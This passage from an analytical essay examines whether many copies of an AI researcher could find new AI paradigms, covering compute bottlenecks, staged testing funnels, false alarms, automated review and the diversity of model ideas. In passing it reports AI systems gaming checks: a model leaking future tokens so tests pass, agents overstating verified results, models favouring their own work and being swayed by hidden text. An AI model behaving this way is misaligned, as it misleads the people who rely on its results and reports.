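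With equal weights, a twofold speed-up from 900 times the labour corresponds to a ρ of about −1, and a 20-fold speed-up to about −0.07. The interviewees' answers therefore cover almost the whole range between a severe bottleneck and a mild one, and five people's guesses cannot narrow it much.

The researchers expected experiments to be a bottleneck but thought AI workers could get much more out of each one by removing subtle bugs, watching experiments constantly and stopping them early. They expected larger gains for small experiments, where most of the effort often goes into writing the code. This fits Helm-Burger's view that cheap researchers help most with unfamiliar ideas at small scale. But the researchers disagreed about whether many small experiments could replace large ones.

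### What companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour and computing power replace each other. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies use over 1% more computing power per researcher when its price relative to wages falls by 1%, labour and computing power are substitutes (σ is above 1), and if the increase is less than 1%, they are complements (σ is below 1).

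Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of the model:

| What researchers need besides labour | Estimated σ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2.58 | Strong substitutes, no ceiling |
| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | Strong complements |

In the second version, the number of experiments is a company's research computing power divided by the computing power it uses for training. Each operation became cheaper over the decade, but the largest models grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. The estimate of σ is negative, which is impossible in the model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were exactly zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

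The data are thin, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a particular problem for the second version, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

The first result also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power. When they used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is just inside the range for complements. With equal weights, however, that value still implies a ceiling of over 300.

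Both versions may apply to a paradigm jump, at different times. The first seems the better guide to early tests of an unfamiliar idea, because those tests can be small. The second is more relevant later, when a company will want near-frontier experiments before it builds its next flagship model on the idea. A wide search could therefore start by using very little computing power and run short of it only once it had several promising candidates.

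### Recent evidence from Anthropic

Newer evidence comes from Anthropic, which already uses AI heavily in its research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining this use. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

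Outsiders can't fully check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but experiments use computing power too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to

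labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

This is the case where ρ = 0, with slightly unequal weights. Doubling the labour speeds up progress by 46%, and doubling both labour and computing power doubles the speed of progress. Once Tadepalli counts the computing power that Anthropic would have added, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. If that is right, Anthropic's experience does not show what extra researchers achieve with a fixed number of chips.

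In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to an OpenAI proposal to limit AI progress by how well models predict text. His response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), reports that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan argued that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan also claimed a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations on a single run.

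Some of the progress appears only after the first stage of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after that stage. But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, largely because of better reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's figures support Davidson on one point. If better algorithms matter more than bigger training runs, a fixed supply of chips need not stop progress, and near-frontier experiments take less computing power than outsiders had assumed. But the figures cover only the computing power used to train a model, not the computing power used in the experiments that produced its algorithms. Kaplan still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research, which is close to Epoch AI's position. All of this progress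 also took place within the current paradigm.

As a rough estimate, suppose a flagship model takes 5 × 10^25 operations and a convincing test of a new approach takes 1% of that. The original budget of 10^26 operations would then be enough for 200 tests. If the company chose 200 directions at random and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, it would have about a 2% chance of finding anything, so it would need a way to choose the 200 that uses less computing power than full tests.

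## How can a promising direction be told from a dead end, and at what cost?

Researchers usually try directions on small models first to choose which ones get a full test, and this works fairly well for refinements. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text. They ranked the collections using models of 150 million parameters, and from this they correctly predicted about 80% of the time which of two collections would be better at a billion parameters, using roughly a fortieth of the computing power.

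A small test of a new approach is easier to get wrong than a small test of a change to the text. Changing the text leaves the rest of the system as it was, while a new approach needs new code and settings and may show no benefit until the model is large.

### Newcomers start untuned

Before training a network, researchers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. After years of work on transformers, researchers know roughly which settings suit that design, but they don't know the right settings for a brand-new approach.

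A poorly tuned baseline can make a new method look more promising than it is. Several groups had claimed that their new optimisers trained language models up to twice as fast as AdamW, the standard one. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) traced many of these claims to comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a popular recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best new optimisers were 1.4 times as fast on small models and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters.

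Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspected that bad tuning was now hurting the new optimisers instead. They worked out how the settings should change as models grow, and three of the new optimisers then stayed about 1.4 times as fast up to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rule for adjusting the settings, the advantage quickly vanished. So the same invention can look like a breakthrough or a disappointment, depending on whether it or its rival was tuned better. Small tuning mistakes are enough to cause this, because a 2% difference in a language model's error can correspond to a 40% difference in computing power.

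The smallest models take the least compute to train, but they are also the hardest to tune. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried random settings on transformers of different sizes. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries four random settings on the smallest model therefore has a 72% chance of missing all the good ones. Lourie and colleagues needed 256 settings at each size to measure accurately how error falls as models grow. With 4 or 16, they found no usable pattern.

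That much tuning is feasible with small models. A run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million. If a million directions split the budget, each gets 10^20 operations, enough for around 850 of the smaller runs. Lourie and colleagues used this method to study where to put the layers that keep a transformer's internal numbers in a stable range, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Their experiments used about as much compute as five runs at a billion parameters and favoured the placement that researchers use today. But they already knew the answer, and both candidates were transformers. An unfamiliar approach may have important settings that nobody has thought of.

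Bugs can also make a good idea look bad, because a mistake in new code often doesn't stop the program and only makes the network learn a little worse. Code for a new approach is more likely to contain such mistakes because it may have had only one user, whereas thousands of people have used the standard code for transformers and reported its faults.

### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had made language models more efficient between 2012 and 2023. An earlier study had estimated the total gain at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern components from small transformers and measured how much more computing power the models then needed. Together, the inventions they tested, including the transformer, gave less than a tenfold gain at small scale. Adding other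 people's estimates for better data and a few other changes still left the total below 100-fold.

Most of the missing gain seemed to come from two changes that help more as models grow. The first was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. By extrapolation, it would have needed 352 times as much at the scale of 2023. The second change, training on more text per parameter, gave a further factor of 3.7. Together they account for a factor of about 1,300 out of the 3,360 that the researchers could explain. That is 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which the researchers used because gains multiply.

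The second change corrected a mistake that came partly from small experiments. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the number of parameters should grow much faster than the amount of text. Developers followed this advice and trained their models on too little text, until a larger study in 2022 found that parameters and text should grow together.

The factor of 352 is uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated far beyond the largest transformer they trained for this comparison, which had 29 million parameters. They also admit that better settings for the LSTMs could shrink the gap. The transformer was already clearly ahead in their smallest tests, so a company that relied on small tests would have underrated it but not abandoned it.

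The worrying case is a method that does worse than its rivals at small scale but better at large scale, which Gundlach and colleagues raise as a possibility. Suppose a new approach is half as efficient as the standard one at 10^20 operations, and its relative efficiency rises 60% with every tenfold increase in compute. It would be five times as efficient at 10^25 operations, but a company that had tested it at 10^20 would need a test 30 times as large, at about 3 × 10^21, just to see it draw level.

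*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a more hopeful explanation of the same evidence. Perhaps researchers developed methods that suit large models because their models kept getting larger. If so, researchers with a fixed supply of chips might find more methods that already work at small scale.

A company can sometimes spot a late developer by testing it at several sizes and extending the trend. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites one AI company that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the computing power. But according to the paper, small runs alone can't show whether small runs are a good guide, so someone has to check with larger ones. Lourie and colleagues could extrapolate reliably over about one order of magnitude. Beyond that, which of two transformer designs came out ahead depended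 on the researchers' assumptions. If both designs would eventually reach the same minimum error, today's design stayed ahead, but if each had its own minimum, the older design seemed to overtake it.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose automated researchers propose 100,000 directions, of which 100 are good. A test passes 80% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Directions that pass go through a second test and then a third, and the tests' errors are independent.

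| | Good directions left | Bad directions left | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| After one round | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| After two rounds | 64 | 250 | 20% |
| After three rounds | 51 | 12 | 80% |

The test is right about 95% of the time, but good directions are so rare that more than 98% of the apparent successes after one round are false. Each further round multiplies the odds that a surviving direction is good by sixteen, because the test passes 80% of good directions and only 5% of bad ones. Each round also loses a fifth of the remaining good directions.

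All of this depends on the errors in each round being independent of those in earlier rounds. Suppose that 1% of the bad directions have a flaw that fools the test every time, and that enough others pass by luck to make the first round's false-alarm rate 5%. After three rounds, about 1,000 bad directions remain with the 51 good ones. If every error repeats, the second and third rounds change nothing, and the company still has 80 good directions and 4,995 bad ones.

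Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) came across a flaw of this kind while developing a system that turns AI-generated ideas into code and tests them, described in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. Several times, a language model changed the attention mechanism in a way that leaked information about future tokens. A network that has access to the token it is supposed to predict will score well every time the test is repeated, so the researchers had to write a separate check in which the network predicts one token at a time.

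False alarms caused by luck are easier to catch. Magnusson and colleagues found that repeated training runs of the same billion-parameter model could differ with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. At that noise level, the luckiest of 100 directions with no real effect would look about 5 points better than average, and the luckiest of 10,000 would look nearly 8 points better. A wider search therefore produces larger false alarms, but a second run with different random numbers exposes most of them.

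*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much bad scoring can hurt a long search. Its agents worked on 30 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. When the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, they did better than 56.8% of human entrants after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72 hours, so two extra days of searching gained them nothing. When the validation data was fixed in advance, the answers were hidden and the scoring was outside the agents' control, they did better than 71.8% after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72.

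Hambardzumyan and colleagues think noise and bugs caused most of these stalls, rather than overfitting, which earlier researchers had blamed. If the agents had been gradually tailoring their solutions to the validation data, choosing the final solution with data the search had never used should have helped, but it made little difference. In some cases a bug produced a perfect validation score, and the search could make no further progress because no later solution could beat it. These competitions have clear right answers, but a company could not always score attempts at a new paradigm so cleanly.

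Missed directions are harder to notice than false alarms. Suppose that 60 of the 100 good directions help only in large models, and pass small tests no more often than bad ones do. The first round keeps 32 of the other 40 but only 3 of these 60. After three rounds, about 20 good directions and 12 bad ones are left, and almost certainly none of the 60. The shortlist would look respectable, and the company could not tell from it which good directions it had missed. It would miss even more if its automated researchers abandoned ambitious aims early.

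### Paying for tests in stages

Funders often give a new project a little money and add more only if it does well. A company can do the same with computing power, by giving the survivors of each round a test ten times as large. Take the earlier budget of 10^26 operations, with 10^20 for each first test and 5 × 10^23 for each full one:

| Stage | Directions | Operations for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
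| Round one | 100,000 | 10^20 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Round two | 5,075 | 10^21 | 0.5 × 10^25 |
| Round three | 314 | 10^22 | 0.3 × 10^25 |
| Full test | 64 | 5 × 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^25 |

The programme uses about half the budget, or roughly $70 million at the prices assumed earlier, and brings about 51 good directions to a full test. If the company spent the same amount on full tests of randomly chosen directions, it could test 100 and would have only a 10% chance of including a good one. Even if the small tests were mediocre and only 20 good directions survived because the rest looked bad at small scale, the company would still do far better than by choosing at random.

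Repeated errors use more of the budget. With the flaw that causes errors in every round, more than 1,000 directions would reach the full test, and testing them all would take over five times the entire budget.

The company also has to decide how strict the first test should be. If it relaxed the test to pass 95% of good directions and 20% of bad ones, about 61 good directions would reach the full test instead of 51, but the programme would use almost all of the 10^26 operations. That doesn't look worthwhile when one success is enough, though it might be if the extra ten directions were likely to include the most valuable ones.

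### What happened when agents ran such a funnel

*DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tested ideas in stages and ran for about a month on 16 GPUs. The system worked on three problems: finding which agent in a team caused a failure, making language models produce text faster, and detecting AI-written text. A language model first scored every idea for likely usefulness, quality and how much the system might learn from it. Coding agents then tested the most promising ideas, and only those that beat the existing method went on to further experiments and a written paper.

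The system produced about 5,000 ideas, tested about 1,100 and found 21 that improved on the method it started from. This took 20,000 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, that is $40,000, or about $1,900 per useful idea, not counting language model fees. Weng and colleagues estimated that testing all 5,000 ideas would have taken more than 100,000 GPU-hours.

The first filter seems to have helped. Weng and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each of three problems, and practically none worked. If random ideas had succeeded as often as the selected ones, about six of the 300 would have worked.

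Experts also looked at 300 of the failures and blamed about 60% of them on mistakes in the code. If that share holds for all the failures, around 650 ideas never got a fair test. If those ideas had succeeded as often as the ones that were tested fairly, there would have been about 30 more successes, which is more than the system found. This is a rough guess, since vague or overcomplicated ideas are probably harder to code correctly. Still, fixing bugs might have helped this search as much as doubling the number of ideas.

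The 21 successes improved existing methods on narrow problems where a test took hours at most. Because so few ideas succeed, Weng and colleagues call the approach impractical for now when each test requires training a large language model from scratch.

Judging ideas before anyone has tried them is harder than the success of DeepScientist's first filter might suggest. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and gave each one idea to carry out, without saying whether a person or a language model had written it. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the work, and other experts then reviewed the results, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

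Before the experiments, the AI ideas had an average overall score of 5.4 out of 10, against 4.6 for the human ideas. Afterward, the AI ideas averaged 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0. The AI ideas' scores clearly fell further, but with only 43 projects, the final difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The early scores were mostly a weak guide to the later ones. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand even tended to be rated less exciting afterward.

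The language model in that study was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now very old, so current models may well have better ideas. The finding about the judges is more likely to last, because they were human experts. DeepScientist's filter had one advantage over those judges, because it could consult the results of the system's earlier experiments. A neglected direction has few such results, so the filter would probably be weakest there.

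### Who reviews the survivors?

Outside mathematics, someone has to judge whether the surviving results are correct, new and important, and this work can pile up quickly. In a few weeks, with $800 a month in subscriptions, Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents produced enough material for 45 papers and 8 experimental programmes. Checking these 53 items properly would take one person more than seven months at three working days each, and Gusev and Bernal Neira think three days is probably too short.

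At the same rate, one person would need about 60 years to review the 5,075 directions that pass round one in the earlier example, but less than a year to review the 64 that pass round three. A company can therefore use expert reviewers at the end of the process but has to automate review at the beginning.

Agents can review other agents' work, and Gusev and Bernal Neira give some evidence for this. Their agents at first reported verified bounds for 269 of 289 optimisation problems. Before any person had looked at the work, a review by other agents found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps. The agents withdrew the claim, repaired the program and ended up with verified bounds for 203 problems.

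Human review is also a low standard to beat. In controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted in manuscripts. Agents can do work that human reviewers rarely have time for, such as repeating calculations. In one study, an agent tried to reproduce calculations from 111 published physics papers and raised serious concerns about roughly two fifths of them.

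The main evidence against relying on agents is that they make the same mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which a panel of nine AI judges was worth only about two independent votes. If each reviewer misses 30% of errors, nine independent reviewers would all miss a given error about 0.002% of the time, while two would both miss it 9% of the time. Other studies found that models favour their own work and that hidden text in a manuscript can manipulate them. These studies tested older models, and using reviewers from different developers should help somewhat, as should running the code again. But a large panel of copies of one model would clearly share the same errors.

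Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that experts check a random sample of the claims that agents have accepted, publish the error rate and repeat the exercise whenever the models change. Measuring false alarms this way takes little work. If experts check 100 accepted claims and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% are wrong.

Having experts examine rejected directions is a poor way to find missed breakthroughs. In the example above, round one rejects 20 good directions along with nearly 95,000 bad ones, so experts would have to examine about 4,700 to find one good one. If its benefit appears only at large scale, they would also need a much larger test to recognise it.

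## How different are the ideas of many copies of one model?

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes when they review work, and the ideas they propose may be just as similar. In a November 2025 podcast interview with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, Dwarkesh Patel said that many people's picture of runaway AI progress involves "a million Ilyas in a server" who all come up with different ideas, and asked how much Sutskever would gain from copies of himself. Sutskever expected diminishing returns. He wanted colleagues who think differently and wasn't sure how much literal copies would add.

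Patel then asked why models from different companies are so similar. Sutskever blamed pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a network learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Companies use much the same text, so their models start out similar. Differences appear in later training, where each company makes its own choices. Sutskever also suggested that competition could lead agents to take different approaches, because an agent that sees others taking one approach has a reason to try another. This is close to Kitcher's argument about prizes.

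Copies of a single model share the later training too. Their outputs differ only because of what operators give them and because the model picks each token partly at random.

### A million draws

Asking a copy for an idea is a bit like drawing a ball from an urn. Suppose the model has M ideas, all equally likely. A particular idea fails to come up in n draws with probability (1 − 1/M)^n, so the expected number of different ideas is

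M × (1 − (1 − 1/M)^n)

If M is 10,000, the numbers are as follows:

| Draws | Different ideas |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 952 |
| 10,000 | 6,321 |
| 50,000 | 9,933 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

The last 950,000 draws add only 67 ideas. If nothing else mattered, a company with a million copies would do just as well with 50,000.

But some ideas are much rarer than others. If an idea has a one in ten million chance of coming up in each draw, the same calculation as for long shots gives it about a 10% chance of coming up at least once in a million draws.

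If 100 different good directions each had a one in ten million chance per draw, a million draws would produce about ten of them on average and almost certainly at least one. A thousand draws would have only a 1% chance of producing any. So large numbers of copies can reach ideas that a small group would miss, even if nearly everything they propose is a repeat. Someone or something must still recognise the ten good proposals among the million. And if the right idea has a one in a trillion chance per draw, a million draws would almost certainly miss it.

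### How often models repeat themselves

The results of an early experiment resembled draws from a smaller version of the urn with equally likely ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a language model generate 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics. To find duplicates, they used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 if the texts are nearly the same and close to 0 if they are unrelated. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8.

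Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas were distinct, and by the end new ones had almost stopped appearing. A model with 200 equally likely ideas would have produced nearly all of them in its first 1,000 attempts. The model tested is now very old, and when copies run out of ideas on one narrow topic, a company could move them to another. With 5,000 topics, the same model could in principle produce a million different ideas.

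For a search for new paradigms, it is more worrying when ideas differ in detail but draw on the same few fields or templates. In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026), ordinary prompting gave 86 to 98 different solutions in roughly 150 attempts, but they drew on only seven or eight fields. The variety stayed low even when the prompt told the model to look for solutions in other fields. Scoring ideas one at a time can't reveal this kind of repetition. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a thousand ideas can each count as novel compared with the literature and still follow a handful of templates.

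Different models also repeat one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the Qwen model wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

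These numbers exaggerate the problem. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, noted that two answers to the same request share a topic, length and tone, so they look similar even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. But neither group had a reliable set of human answers for comparison, and people also repeat ideas, such as comparing time to a river.

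When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. There was also a long tail of rarer metaphors, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. This looks more like the urn with rare ideas than the urn with a fixed stock. Much of the tail came from answers that offered several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 metaphors appeared only in those answers. A company might therefore get more variety by asking each copy for a list than by asking more copies for one idea each.

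### Tang and Yang's comparison with human papers

Metaphors are a long way from research. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared AI research ideas with human papers in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power. Each run started with the titles and abstracts of five related papers. An agent then had to propose a new research question and a method. Tang and Yang used five agent frameworks:

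- a single request to the model
- AI Scientist, which criticises and revises its own idea
- ResearchAgent, which develops a problem, a method and an experiment in stages
- Agent Laboratory, in which a simulated postdoc and PhD student discuss a plan
- Co-Scientist, which holds a tournament between competing hypotheses

All five methods included an instruction to produce novel ideas, and all but the single request let the agent search for more papers. Across five language models, 232,800 runs produced 219,655 usable ideas.

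| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth (average difference between two ideas in the same area) | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The first two measures are one minus the cosine similarity, so a higher number means more difference. The human papers were the starting papers for breadth, but for the other measures they were later papers that cited at least one starting paper.

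The AI ideas were less varied than human papers in 11 of the 12 broad fields. In mathematics they were more varied by 0.008, which is small enough to be chance, and they still stayed closer to the starting papers than people did. This variety probably doesn't explain the successes of 2026 in mathematics, because those agents mostly worked on problems that people had given them and so did not need to come up with varied questions.

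Mixing models or frameworks helped only a little. Two ideas from different models differed by 0.570 on average, and two from different frameworks by 0.572. Either kind of mixing closed about a third of the gap with human papers. More elaborate frameworks did not reliably help. Agent Laboratory prompts its agents to come up with something "unlike anything seen before", but had the lowest breadth of the five frameworks, at 0.541.

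Tang and Yang also checked which part of each idea was new. About 90% of the ideas used a method that wasn't in the five starting papers, but only 10.5% had a new research question. The lack of new questions is a bad sign if a new paradigm requires choosing a different problem. It matters less if the problem stays the same, such as getting a machine to learn from examples, and only the method has to change.

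### How much the gap means

A breadth of 0.554 is 7.5% below the human figure, which hardly suggests that all the copies had the same idea. But unusual ideas matter most for long shots, and they barely affect an average. If 1% of the AI ideas had been very unusual, with a difference of 0.9 from every other idea, breadth would have risen only from 0.554 to 0.561. We therefore can't tell from the published averages whether human papers are slightly more varied throughout or AI agents lack the rare outliers that a company would be looking for.

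The comparison of distances is somewhat unfair to the agents, which had to ground each proposal in five related papers. A human paper had to cite only one of the five, perhaps in passing, so it may be about something quite different. The keyword and citation measures are even less suitable for judging long shots. A neglected direction is by definition not among next year's most common topics. Tang and Yang estimated an AI idea's citations from the 20 most similar human papers, so an idea in an unpopular area scores badly however good it is. Among human papers, this estimate correlated only weakly with actual citations (0.155).

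Similarity scores also partly reflect wording. In an example from *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026), two people both recommended eating more fruit, but their sentences had a similarity of only 0.37. Two AI proposals, one for a smart kettlebell and one for a smart jump rope, scored 0.71, largely because both described sensors, tracking and an app. Tang and Yang reduced this problem by having one model, Gemma, summarise the question and method of every idea and paper before comparing them. That should remove many differences in style, but it may also lose details that make an idea unusual.

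The choice of models is the most obvious weakness. Four of the five were small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters, and they produced about 99% of the ideas. GPT-5.4, the only large one, made just 2,400 runs, all from 2022 papers. It had the lowest breadth of the five, 0.518 against 0.585 for the corresponding human papers. One large model isn't enough to establish a trend, but the result doesn't support the hope that more capable models will automatically produce more varied ideas.

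*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) gives more encouraging results for newer models. It studied ideas for products that college students might buy for less than $50. Recent models produced more varied ideas than older ones, though still less varied than people's. The range widened without levelling off as the number of ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, and nearly matched the range of human ideas. But the models rarely produced some kinds of ideas that people had, and generating more ideas helped much less with those. A neglected paradigm could be an idea of that kind.

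### Making the copies differ

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) divides the sources of variety among agents into chance, perspective and constitution. Chance is the easiest to add, since a company can make the model choose less likely tokens more often. Patel thought this just produced gibberish, and Deng and colleagues found that it did not close the gap in variety between models and people.

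Instructions can give copies of one model different perspectives. Deng and colleagues argue that people have varied ideas because each person knows only a small part of what humanity knows. A birdwatcher asked for a fitness product might think of an app that plans hikes around bird migration. A language model blends everyone's knowledge, so separate copies tend to start from the same perspective. Deng and colleagues gave each copy the background of a different ordinary person. The copies' ideas then differed more from one another, but each copy stuck more closely to its own theme. To counter that, they had each copy write short titles first, make them more different from one another and then write out the ideas. With both changes, the copies' ideas were more varied than people's. The results held for newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

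That is good evidence that instructions can make a large difference, at least for fitness products. Rewording alone does less. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. In research, a copy with an unusual persona may also produce ideas that are merely strange. In *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025), more varied personas increased the variety of research ideas, and so did adding more agents. However, *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes how communication can also make agents converge.

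Giving copies different papers to read may vary their ideas more than giving them different personalities. Tang and Yang's agents stayed close to whatever they had read. This limits how far they explore, but if copies stay near their starting papers, a company can control where they search by choosing the papers. It could give each copy a different set of forgotten papers, so that most of the variety would come from the papers' human authors. In Tang and Yang's data, ideas that started from papers across an area were about 92% as varied as human papers from that area. This approach should suit a search for neglected work, like the first diffusion paper, better than a search for ideas that nobody has written about.

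Copies could also keep separate memories. A copy that has spent a month on networks that learn like the brain will have notes and failed experiments that others lack, and these should lead it to try different things next. This seems promising, but there is little direct evidence for it because most experiments on how varied copies' ideas are start every copy without memories of earlier work.

A company can change the models themselves, which is what Singer and Garzino Demo mean by constitution. Terwiesch and colleagues got more variety by pooling ideas from several companies' models, while Tang and Yang gained little from pooling. A company can also train a model for variety. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to have more original ideas. The model's score for covering seven broad kinds of research rose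 from 0.738 to 0.943, equivalent to covering about 1.4 more of the seven. A much larger company could presumably do this with a much better model, and could also use search algorithms that reward novelty directly.

The simplest remedy is still for a manager to assign a direction to each group of copies, but then the variety of ideas depends on the manager's list. If one model writes the list, it will have that model's blind spots, so it would be sensible to add directions from old papers, other companies' models and human specialists. People with odd ideas would be especially useful, and the company would need only their suggestions, not years of their work.

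Increasing variety is worthwhile only if it leads to better results, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites work by Audran-Reiss and colleagues (2025) in which agents with more varied ideas did better on a set of machine-learning competitions. *FML-bench* (2026) found no significant link between variety and performance among six research agents on 18 tasks. But agents that searched more broadly tended to do better when improvements were rare, while agents that kept building on their best result tended to do better when improvements were common. Long shots are an extreme case of rare improvements, so variety probably matters more for them than for the usual tests.

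### When every copy rejects the same idea

Copies both propose ideas and decide which ones deserve a test, whether a poor first result comes from a bug or a real failure, and when to give up. If they share a wrong opinion about a direction, proposing it more often won't help.

Suppose a good direction comes up once in every 100,000 proposals, and a typical judge has a 10% chance of approving it. If each proposal goes to a judge with an independent opinion, the direction has a new 10% chance of approval each time it comes up. If all the judges are copies with the same opinion, there is a 10% chance that they all approve it and a 90% chance that they all reject it.

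| Proposals | Chance of a test with independent judges | Chance with identical judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 63% | 10% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | 10% |

Correlated judgment may matter more than correlated proposals. When copies repeat each other's proposals, they waste some tokens, but more draws can still turn up a rare idea. A shared mistake in judgment can make the copies reject that idea every time, and if their judgment is identical, running ten times as many makes no difference. If they judged independently, one of them would eventually support a good direction that kept coming up.

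The history of stomach ulcers shows how this can happen among people. Singer and Garzino Demo recount that doctors had two theories of the cause, excess acid and bacteria. In 1954 an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria, and nearly everyone stopped looking for them. A few researchers kept working on the bacterial theory, and in the 1980s it turned out to be right. If the researchers had been a million copies of one model that found the 1954 study convincing, there might have been nobody left to work on it. Copies that had learned from the literature to judge generative models by compression would probably have passed over diffusion in 2015 too.

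*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. On multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen wrong answers at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement is probably harmless, because good models may rule out the implausible answers and choose the same tempting one. Still, a company can't count on better models to disagree more.

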